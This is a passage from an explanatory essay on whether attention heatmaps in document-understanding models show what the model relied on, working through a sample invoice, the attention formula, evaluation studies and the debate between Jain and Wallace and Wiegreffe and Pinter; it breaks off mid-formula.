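# Attention maps as evidence of what a document model relies on

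## How a document model reads a page and how an attention map is made

A document model is a neural network that takes an image of a page, sometimes with its recognised text and layout, and classifies the page, extracts fields from it or answers questions about it. The pages usually come from invoices, receipts, forms and contracts. Most document models today are transformers, which represent their input as a sequence of vectors called tokens and update each token with information from the others through a mechanism called attention. Each of the other tokens has an attention weight, a share between 0 and 1, in that update. If some of the tokens represent patches of the page image, anyone with access to the model's internals can overlay their weights on the page as a heatmap, called an attention map.

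Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *DocVXQA* that existing methods for explaining a model's answers about documents rely mainly on attention maps, and that these maps are often noisy. What a map can show depends on the model and on several choices made by the person who draws it.

The example throughout is a one-page invoice. It has a logo and the supplier's address at the top, a table of items in the middle, and three lines at the lower right: subtotal 1,000.00, tax 200.00, total 1,200.00. The question is "What is the total amount?", and the right answer is 1,200.00.

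### What goes in and what comes out

Some document models need OCR (optical character recognition), separate software that finds the printed words and outputs each with the coordinates of a box around it. Others work from the pixels alone. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) sorts models by whether they need OCR and whether they are built around a large language model. For discussing attention maps, it is convenient to divide models into three kinds: encoders that receive recognised text, encoder-decoders that receive only an image, and vision-language models.

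An encoder turns a sequence of vectors into a richer sequence of the same length. *LayoutLMv3* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2022) runs OCR over the page and splits the text into at most 512 tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It also shrinks the page image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. Each patch becomes a visual token, the vector that represents it inside the model. Text and visual tokens form one sequence in which every token can attend to every other. The model answers by picking a start and an end among the text tokens and returning the words between them, without generating new text.

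This design limits what a map over the patches can reveal. On an A4 page, one patch covers about 15 by 21 millimetres, enough to hold the subtotal, tax and total together, and shrinking the page leaves a printed digit roughly two pixels high. LayoutLMv3 therefore receives the figure 1,200.00 as recognised text and can hardly get it from the pixels. A heatmap over the patches leaves out the text input that carries the digits, unless it also shows the weights on the text tokens. The image does help, though only slightly on some tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained a version with no image input, it scored 88.64 out of 100 on FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, against 89.78 for the version with patches and the full set of training objectives.

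*LiLT* (Wang, Jin and Ding, 2022) leaves the image out of its architecture. The model has one stream for the words and another for the boxes around them, and in every layer each stream adds the other's attention scores to its own. Shading the word boxes by attention weight still produces a map that will look much like any other heatmap. However, the map shows weights on words and coordinates, since the model has no visual tokens, and each weight mixes a match in wording with a match in position.

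A third encoder, *DocFormer*, by Appalaraju, Jasani and colleagues, does take in the image, but within each layer the words attend only to the word sequence and the visual tokens only to the visual sequence, and the layer then adds the two results. There is therefore no attention weight from a word to an image patch. Mapping attention onto the page is harder still because a learned linear step turns the grid of image features into a fixed 512 vectors before attention begins, and one such vector need not correspond to one place on the page.

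Image-only models have a second half, the decoder, which writes the answer token by token. *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, Donut. Its encoder receives the page at 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, and its decoder receives the question as the start of the text it continues. Each decoder token can attend to the text before it and, in a separate step, to the encoder's entire output. Inside the encoder, patches attend to one another only within local windows that shift between layers, and neighbouring patches merge along the way, so the decoder receives a coarser grid than the one that entered the encoder.

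Donut's encoder never receives the question, so its attention over the invoice is the same for "What is the total amount?" and "Who sent this?". A map made from those attention weights cannot explain an answer to either question in particular. Only the decoder's attention to the page can vary with the question.

*Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the question as a header at the top of the page image. The encoder then processes the question and invoice together as patches, so a patch with the word "Total" on the invoice can attend to the patch with the word "total" in the header. Any attention map over this input includes a strip at the top that shows the question, and this strip may well be bright. The patches are also finer. Pix2Struct keeps the proportions of the page and fits as many patches as its sequence length allows, which was 2,048 in pretraining. On an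 A4 page, each patch is then about five and a half millimetres square, the height of a line of print.

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image as a sequence of visual tokens together with text. In the usual design, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The page commonly comes before the question, in which case the visual tokens carry no information about the question, and the two are linked only by attention from the question and answer tokens back to the page. Souibgui and colleagues credit large models of this kind, including GPT-4, with new best results on document questions, but note that they are often closed. Nobody outside the company can read a closed model's weights, so customers have no attention maps to interpret. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as moving towards models that generate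 text. The smaller encoders remain a prominent choice for structured tasks, partly because a firm can run them in-house and keep its documents private.

### The formula

The core of attention is the same in all of these models. From each token the model computes three vectors by multiplying the token with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V. Then

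attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector. In words: take one token's query and multiply it with every key, which gives one number per token, larger where query and key point the same way. Divide by √d, so that longer vectors do not produce larger scores merely by being longer. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally, multiply each value vector by its weight and add them all up. The token receives that sum.

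Several document models also add terms for position to the attention scores. *DocPolarBERT* (Uthayasooriyar, Ly and colleagues, 2025) adds one term for the distance between two text boxes and one for the angle. A high attention weight in such a model may therefore reflect the boxes' positions as much as their contents.

Suppose the invoice had only four patches: the amount 1,200.00, the word "Total", blank margin and the logo. The query belongs to the token the model will use to produce its answer, and after division by √d the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

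The blank margin still gets some weight, because a softmax never returns exactly zero. Scores of 7, 6, 5 and 5 would have given the same four weights, because only the differences between scores matter. Each weight also depends on the number of patches. If the same two patches were among the 196 of LayoutLMv3, and all the others had a score of 0, the weight on the amount would fall from 0.61 to under 0.04, and the 194 irrelevant patches would together get 95 per cent of the weight. The amount would still rank first, so a map of these weights could look just as convincing as the map of the four.

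Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same sequence. An encoder uses it to pass information between patches. Cross-attention takes its queries from one sequence and its keys and values from another, as when Donut's decoder uses information from the encoded page.

A transformer computes attention many times. Each layer has several heads, each with its own three matrices and therefore its own weights, and the layer combines their outputs. The base version of LayoutLMv3 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 weights from any one token to any one patch; the large version has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 384. Each attention step also has a residual connection, which adds the combined output to the vector the token already had. The token therefore keeps its earlier content whatever the weights are, and the weights describe only what is added. By the later layers,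 a visual token has taken in information from many other patches, but the map still shows its weight on the patch where it started.

### From weights to a heatmap

To draw a map for the invoice, someone first has to choose an output token. A model that writes its answer will probably split 1,200.00 into several tokens, each with its own row of weights. The row for the first "1" may differ from the row for the final zeros. LayoutLMv3 writes no answer token, so the choice is instead between the text token it marked as the start of the answer, a word of the question, and a special token that stands for the whole input.

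The next step is to combine the weights from different layers and heads. Some people average the heads in the last layer, and some average over all layers. Others take the largest weight that any head gives to a patch, or multiply the matrices of successive layers (attention rollout). The table continues the four-patch example with a second head, whose scores are 0, 0, 0 and 3.

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
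|---|---|---|---|
| Amount "1,200.00" | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Word "Total" | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Blank margin | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Logo | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A map from head 1 shows attention concentrated on the total, while a map from the average of the heads is brightest on the logo. Both maps correctly show the weights from the same model giving the same answer. Patterns like head 2's also occur in practice, because some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention whatever the question.

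In a model that mixes text and visual tokens, the person making the map then discards the attention weights on the text. If the text received 0.9 of the total weight, the map shows only the remaining 0.1. This remainder is usually rescaled to fill the whole colour range, and readers can't tell from the picture how small it was.

The mapmaker arranges the remaining numbers, one per patch, in the patch grid, which is 14 by 14 for LayoutLMv3. Enlarging this grid to the size of the page requires a rule for filling the space between patch centres. Keeping the hard edges of each patch shows how coarse the measurement was. Smooth interpolation turns the squares into blobs, and a blob's peak can seem to sit on one printed line when the patch covered three.

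The last step is setting the colour scale, which may influence a viewer the most. Software commonly stretches the scale so that the largest weight in each map is deep red. The weight of under 0.04 from the 196-patch case then has the same colour as the 0.61. The choice of threshold can have a similar effect. With the averages in the table, colouring every patch above half the maximum marks both the logo and the amount, while a cut-off at 0.4 marks only the logo.

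Two published examples show how much attention maps can differ. Kim and colleagues mapped the cross-attention of Donut's decoder and found that it fell on the correct text regions of a document the model had not seen before, although nobody had trained the model to locate text. They describe the maps as an auxiliary indicator. Souibgui and colleagues mapped the raw, uncorrected attention weights from the last layer of a document question-answering model. Asked which cigarette's tagline read "Pleasure to burn since 1913", the model correctly answered "Camel". They report that such maps tend to highlight every occurrence of the answer on the page without showing why it was the answer. The models, pages and mapping choices all differ, so these examples do not establish which kind of map is better.

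I have found no agreed recipe among these options, and the neighbouring literature has none either.

 

Saifullah and colleagues describe the same difficulty for attribution methods, a different family of explanations that score each input by its effect on the output. Adding up the scores by word instead of by line, or by pixel instead of by patch, changes both the explanation and how well it does in a test. They know of no principled guidelines for making this choice for documents.

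### Training and scoring

A document model usually learns in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses millions of pages without questions about them. Donut learns to read out all the text on a page, LayoutLMv3 to restore hidden words and patches, and Pix2Struct to turn partly masked screenshots of web pages into simplified HTML. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller labelled set for a specific task.

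DocVQA is a common dataset for questions about pages. It has 50,000 questions on more than 12,000 images of typed, printed and handwritten pages, with 39,463 questions for training, 5,349 for validation and 5,188 for testing.

Accuracy on such a set is the share of answers that are exactly right. The usual score for DocVQA, ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity), is more lenient. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer, divides by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. A similarity of 0.5 or less counts as 0, and the score is the average over all questions. This leniency makes sense for small reading errors, but it can also give high scores to answers read from the wrong line. On the invoice, a model that answers with the subtotal, 1,000.00, instead of the correct 1,200.00 scores 0.875, because only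 one of the eight characters differs.

On a scale of 0 to 100, Donut reached an ANLS of 67.5, the two sizes of Pix2Struct 72.1 and 76.6, and the two sizes of LayoutLMv3 78.76 and 83.37. These figures date from 2021 and 2022, and larger models have since passed them. Lee and colleagues cite a model that scored 81 using only the recognised text and its positions, with no image. Evidently, many DocVQA questions can be answered without the image once OCR has extracted the text. Neither accuracy nor ANLS records where on the page an answer came from, which is what attention maps are supposed to show.

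During training, the training program repeatedly shows the model a batch of examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters, often made at the end of an epoch. Drawing the map for the same invoice and question at each checkpoint produces a series of maps that can be compared.

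However, the number of parameter adjustments in an epoch depends on the size of the training set and the batch size. Uthayasooriyar and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 epochs in batches of 16, so on FUNSD, which has 149 training pages, each epoch made ten adjustments. In Huang and colleagues' batches of 128, one pass through the DocVQA training questions takes about 308 adjustments, and they made 100,000 for the smaller model, which is roughly 320 epochs. Two maps made one epoch apart may therefore be separated by ten small adjustments or several hundred.

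People draw two conclusions from these maps. When a map is bright over 1,200.00, they conclude that the model relied on that region, meaning that a different figure printed there would have changed the answer. When the same patch is bright at checkpoint after checkpoint, they conclude that the model is grounded in the page, meaning that it relies on the part that supports the answer. In the first case, they infer a cause from the region's share in a weighted sum. In the second, they infer that it is the right cause because that share is stable.

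## What a map could be evidence of: attention, reliance, grounding and reasoning

Someone who points to a bright patch over 1,200.00 may be making any of four claims:

1. **Attention.** The model gave the region a large attention weight, in the layers and heads that went into the map.
2. **Reliance.** The answer depended on the region, so different content there would have changed it.
3. **Grounding.** The region on which the answer depended is the part of the page that supports the answer.
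4. **Reasoning.** The model got from that region to the answer by steps a person would accept.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and the map establishes only attention. Altering the invoice can make each claim hold while the next one fails.

Suppose the supplier also prints "Amount due: 1,200.00" in a box under the address, and the map is bright only over the total at the lower right. The model can still answer from the box if someone covers the total, and from the total if someone covers the box. A test that covers one region at a time would therefore find that the answer depends on neither the bright region nor the box, even though the figure appears nowhere else on the page.

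A model can also rely on a region that doesn't ground its answer. A model trained on invoices with 20 per cent tax might learn to guess the total from the table of items. Changing a price in the table would then change the answer, which shows that the model relies on the table. Its answer is right on this invoice but would be wrong on one with a delivery charge or a lower tax rate. The items are relevant to the total, but the question is about the amount the supplier billed, and only the total line settles that. Deciding which region supports an answer requires a judgement about the question, so nobody can settle it by measuring something inside the model.

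The model might also pick 1,200.00 because it is the largest amount on the page. If someone changes the figure to 1,300.00, the answer changes to match, and the figure is the correct evidence, so the answer is grounded. But picking the largest amount gives the wrong answer if the supplier prints a credit limit of 5,000.00 in the footer. A tester would discover this only by changing a part of the page where the map is dark.

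Each claim needs different evidence. The attention weights are enough to show what the model attends to. To show reliance, a tester has to change the page and ask the question again. To show grounding, someone also has to mark the region that supports the answer. Showing reasoning takes many altered pages, because "take the largest amount" and "take the amount beside the word Total" give the same answer on the original invoice. The model may still rely on a patch that is dark on the map, since earlier layers may already have copied the patch's content into other tokens.

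### Correct answers without the image

A model can receive an image and give answers that do not depend on it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a radiograph showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one used only the image. The researchers kept each question fixed and either swapped the radiograph for another patient's, with the same or the opposite correct answer, or blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as the evidence.

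One of the vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes whatever radiograph it received. The study drew no attention maps, but anyone with access to the model could draw one, because a softmax always gives the visual tokens some weight. The map might even be bright over the diseased part of the lung, although changing the radiograph would not change the answer.

MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that never received an image, scored 55.3 per cent over all the questions, higher than two of the five vision-language models. It scored 91.8 per cent on the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, where a system that always answered Yes would have scored 100. For the questions that do require the radiograph, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on Yes cases and No cases so that a constant answer gets 50. The text-only model scored 53.0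 on this measure and the best vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, scored 63.4. The better models therefore did use the image, but it improved their scores by only about ten points.

Even the three vision-language models that used the image did not always rely on the marked region. Blacking out that region changed between 17.5 and 33.5 per cent of their correct answers. An equally large black rectangle in a far corner changed 3 to 10 per cent, so the disturbance that any rectangle causes does not explain the whole effect. The answers that did not change are harder to interpret, because some findings spread beyond the rectangle. When two radiologists checked 120 of the marked regions, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. The models' confidence did not indicate whether an answer depended on the marked region either. Gemma-4-26B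 gave its correct answers an average probability of 97.9 per cent when they depended on the region and 99.7 per cent when they did not.

These results do not carry over directly to invoices, because a model that can guess "Yes" from the question alone is very unlikely to guess an amount such as 1,200.00. Guessing is a greater risk for questions such as "Does this invoice include tax?", to which the answer is nearly always the same. Document models that use OCR can also get the amount from the recognised text instead of the image.

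### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that its bright regions are the ones the model relied on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or the model is correct.

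Faithfulness is a property of the map, while grounding is a property of the model. If a model guesses the total from the items, as in the earlier example, a faithful map of it would be bright over the table and look wrong. An unfaithful map might be bright over the printed total, and someone choosing between the two by eye would choose it. Someone who saw only the map that is bright over the table could not tell whether the model or the method of drawing the map was at fault. A convincing map is therefore evidence only of plausibility.

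Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who knew how the model had reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against regions that people have marked as correct, because such marks reflect what a model ought to use, and an explanation has to account for wrong answers as well. That objection is right for maps, but the marks are still useful for checking grounding. The way to do this is to compare the marked region with the region that an intervention has shown the model relied on.

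Even if people work better with the maps, that doesn't show that the maps reflect how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Mistaking a useful map for a faithful one could do serious harm in some settings. For example, they argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

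Their alternative is to treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and to test it by erasing those parts (a deletion test) or keeping only those parts (a sufficiency test). They note that using heatmaps this way assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, which they do not necessarily endorse. The invoice with two totals violates this assumption, because the effect of covering one total depends on whether the other is visible.

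They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input than whether it is faithful at all. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Researchers have not settled how to measure the degree of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still depend on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

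### Comparing maps with people

Before this distinction was common, one way to assess attention maps was to compare them with where people look. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer. The sharpened regions formed a human attention map. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened photographs, answered 78.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0 per cent for people who saw the originals, so the sharpened regions evidently contained nearly all the visual information needed to answer.

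Das and colleagues then ranked the regions of each photograph by human attention and by model attention and correlated the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models predated the widespread use of transformers, and the most accurate of them had an average correlation of 0.264. Maps from a program that predicts where people look without a question in mind matched human attention more closely, at 0.497. Two people's maps for the same question correlated at 0.623.

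On these numbers, a map that ignored the question resembled human attention more than a map made for the question did. But the program's maps were strongly biased towards the centre of the picture, and the human maps were too, to a lesser degree. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with a central blob, the program's correlation fell to −0.063 and the model's to 0.114. The model now scored higher, so the program's lead had come from its bias towards the centre, but the model's agreement with people was still weak. Das and colleagues gave no figure for agreement between people on the reduced set, so it is hard to know how high a model could have scored.

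Invoices have a similar bias because totals are usually near the lower right. A map that was always bright there would agree with people on many questions about totals, whatever the model had done. Even perfect agreement would only have shown that the maps were plausible, because Das and colleagues did not test which regions the models relied on.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether attention maps help people predict when a model will be right. The model was a transformer that answered questions about photographs, and each map averaged its last-layer attention over all heads. Paid participants saw a photograph and a question, with or without the map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. They received a bonus for correct predictions. Their predictions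 were correct 57.18 per cent of the time without maps and 56.87 per cent with them.

The participants tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant object. But the maps did this almost regardless of whether the answer was right. Ray and colleagues compared the maps with the human maps from Das and colleagues and found an average correlation of 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the map highlighted a truck, but the model called it a pickup instead of a dump truck. The equivalent for an invoice is a map centred on the three lines at the lower right when the model wrongly answers with the subtotal.

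They also trained a module to produce maps like the human ones. The correlations rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so the maps became more plausible in both cases but hardly more useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Two other groups saw differently chosen attention maps together with "error maps", which highlight regions where the model is likely to go wrong. Their predictions were correct about 60 per cent of the time. No group saw the new attention maps alone, so the study cannot show how much of this three-point gain came from them.

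Ray and colleagues also built something close to Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. They devised a score for how well a map's relevance separates right answers from wrong ones, and the ordinary attention maps scored 0.4. A fixed blob in the centre of every picture scored 2.35. A blob that stayed in the centre when a separate predictor expected a right answer, and became random otherwise, scored 14.51. As they acknowledge, these maps are not faithful to the model's inner workings, though they may help someone guess whether the model is right.

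Lotfinia and colleagues compared people and models in a way that comes closer to measuring reliance. Two radiologists read 200 cases, then altered versions of the same radiographs. Blacking out the marked region changed 38.4 per cent of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3 per cent of the other's. For the three vision-language models that used the image, the figures were between 20.5 and 27.7 per cent. Yet the radiologists were right in 86.0 and 82.0 per cent of the cases, and the best system in 73.0 per cent, so similar dependence on a region evidently does not imply similar skill in interpreting it. Both radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the evidence, so their figures also reflect how much evidence remained outside it. Even with the same instructions, their figures differed almost threefold, so where an expert looks is not one fixed standard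 for scoring a model.

Ratings of how good a map looks are a more direct measure of plausibility, and Souibgui and colleagues collected some for DocVXQA.

### Reading reasoning from attention

In *VisQA*, Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) hope to find more in attention than most researchers do. Their working hypothesis is that a model's reasoning steps are observable in its attention weights. They define reasoning as the opposite of exploiting biases in the training data. A model that answers "yellow" to every question about the colour of a banana exploits a bias, even though it is usually right.

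VisQA is an interactive tool for inspecting a transformer that answers questions about photographs. It shows each head separately, including the attention between words and objects, and so keeps much of the information that an averaged heatmap loses. This makes the hypothesis more credible than it would be for a single picture. On the invoice, one head might link "total" in the question to "Total" on the page, and another might link that word to the amount beside it. A model that took the largest amount would not need these links and might instead compare the amounts with one another.

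Still, a model could have both links and choose the amount in some other way. VisQA lets the user partly check this by switching off a head and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the head mattered for that answer. The test doesn't establish whether the head did what its map suggests, or whether the same steps would work on another page. Jaunet and colleagues present the link between attention and reasoning as a hypothesis that guided their design, so it should not be cited as a finding.

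Recent work on documents interprets attention in a similar way. *DocSEAM* (Nguyen and Loy, 2026) addresses documents in which a sentence or table continues on the next page. Vision-language models usually encode each page separately, but DocSEAM adds a module that passes information from the preceding and following pages into each page's visual tokens before those tokens reach the language model.

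To explain why this helps, Nguyen and Loy show attention maps from successive layers for one question, which asks which pages contain a quoted passage. The passage runs across a page break. With the module, attention concentrates on the passage by layer 7, while a comparable pattern appears only at layer 11 without it. They infer that the module makes the evidence easier for the language model to access. They call the example representative but do not report how often the pattern occurs or test whether covering the passage changes the answer.

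The same part of the paper has a test with 1,500 questions, and a reader could easily take it as confirmation of the maps. It scores only the answers:

| Task (500 questions each) | Original model | Fine-tuned without DocSEAM | Fine-tuned with DocSEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name both pages of a passage that crosses a break | 50.2% | 65.0% | 85.8% |
| Name the page of a passage on one page | 86.0% | 70.0% | 94.2% |
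| Say whether a passage is on a given page | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.0% |

The large gain on passages that cross a break shows that the model with DocSEAM names the right pages more often, but not whether earlier attention is the reason. Another experiment provides better causal evidence, though about a different claim. When the module received copies of the same page in place of its real neighbours, accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents, fell from 58.3 to 45.1 per cent. The content of neighbouring pages therefore affects the model's overall performance, but this result does not identify the region behind any one answer.

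Nguyen and Loy also measured the module's gates, learned values that strengthen or weaken attention between pages. Averaged over 200 groups of three pages, the gates were 2.8 to 3.9 times as open at the page edge where text would continue as at the opposite edge. This is a regular pattern, not a hand-picked example. However, the training objective included a weak term that pushed the gates towards those edges, and Nguyen and Loy note that they did not separate its effect from the effect of learning the task. Connecting the maps with the answers would require covering the highlighted passages in many documents and checking whether the model is right more often when its attention reaches the passage early.

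## The argument over whether attention weights explain a prediction

The dispute over attention as an explanation began with text classifiers, programs that decide, for example, whether a film review is positive or negative. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights do not reliably show which words were responsible for a prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction. In their tests, neither held consistently.

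Their models were much simpler than models that read pages. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, which may contain information from any other word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has only one set of weights, so drawing a map doesn't require choosing a head or layer.

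### The case against

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted. Jain and Wallace compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

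On the IMDB film reviews, attention and the gradient had an average τ of 0.37, meaning they ranked about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Across all the datasets, the average τ between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. On every dataset but one, the gradient and leave-one-out agreed more closely with each other than either did with attention.

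When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation (τ) between attention and gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers the correlation by mixing information across words before attention is applied. The vector at a highly weighted word's position may then mostly contain information from elsewhere in the text.

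Jain and Wallace's other experiment changed a trained model's attention weights and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on the word "waste", and the model gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. For this review, they found a set that put the attention on "was" and still gave 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the prediction, so a heatmap of either set would mislead.

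"Attention is not Explanation" reports a search, run on whole datasets, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while changing the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The paper measures this difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence was close to this maximum. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the model had predicted diabetes, different weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of the disease.

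In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes.

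Erasing the highest attention weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But the effect was often tiny. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, neither erasure changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is partly redundant, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences.

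One study erased attention weights from the highest ranked down until the model's decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few erasures. Ranking by gradient often took fewer. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models that attend to hundreds of words, the decision often changed only after a large share of the weights had been erased, many more than the few that would look bright on a heatmap.

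The results here also depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed the words. Decisions changed sooner when each vector could draw only on a few neighbouring words, and sooner still without an encoder. In models with no encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as the gradient, or better.

### Two patches with the same content

A small calculation shows why different weights can give the same output. Take again the invoice with 1,200.00 in both the total line and the "Amount due" box, and suppose that the patches over the two figures have the same value vector, (2, 1). With weights of 0.9 on the total and 0.1 on the box, attention returns

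0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (2, 1) = (2, 1).

Suppose an attention layer has the same value vector, (2, 1), for the total on a page and for a box elsewhere on it. The layer then returns (2, 1) for any two weights that add up to 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a map that is bright over the total, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give one that is bright over the box, but everything the model computes from the returned vector is the same in both cases. The output therefore does not determine the weights.

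Different attention weights can produce the same output even when the value vectors differ. For example, if a head attends to 196 patches with value vectors of 64 numbers each, keeping its output fixed puts 64 conditions on the weights, and requiring them to add up to 1 adds one more. That leaves at least 131 independent ways to change the 196 weights without changing the head's output. Since a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, the weights can always move in each of these directions, though possibly only slightly.

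The weights the model learned may still be informative even if other weights would give the same output. Suppose someone alters the figure in the total line so that its value vector becomes (4, 1), and the weights stay the same. The output is now (3.8, 1) with a weight of 0.9 on the total, but (2.2, 1) with a weight of 0.1. The two sets of weights give the same output for the original invoice but different outputs when the total changes, and that difference is what matters for reliance. In a real model, the new figure would probably change the weights as well.

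Erasing weights would not reveal this difference. If the total's weight is set to zero, the box gets a weight of 1 and the output is still (2, 1). Setting the box's weight to zero instead gives the total a weight of 1 and the same output. This may explain some of the decisions that did not change when Serrano and Smith erased weights.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but make two objections to the alternative weights.

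One objection to Jain and Wallace's argument is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. They never showed that a single model could produce all of those weights, so the alternatives are not equally good explanations of what a model did.

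The other objection is that an explanation need not be unique. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number. With so many weights and one output, it would be surprising if only one set of weights produced that output. Other sets can exist without making the model's own set false or meaningless.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests of when attention carries information. The simplest is to train the same model with all attention weights equal. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and is 1 for a perfect model. On two sets of news texts, equal weights gave 0.960 and 0.934, against 0.964 and 0.942 for learned attention. Attention hardly matters on those texts, so there is no reason to expect it to explain the predictions, and changing it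 can't show whether attention works as an explanation. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test measures how much the weights vary when only a model's random starting values change. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models this way. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the weights stayed much the same. On diabetes notes that the model classed as negative, they differed widely between training runs, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

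In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and so cannot use context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, for which the researchers trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original model's predictions but attends to different words.

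| Weights given to the simple model (F1) | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, and more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse than the original ones on three datasets but equally well on the anaemia notes, perhaps because the adversary could not move as far from the original attention on that dataset.

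To train the adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter minimised

distance between the two models' predictions − λ × difference between their attention weights,

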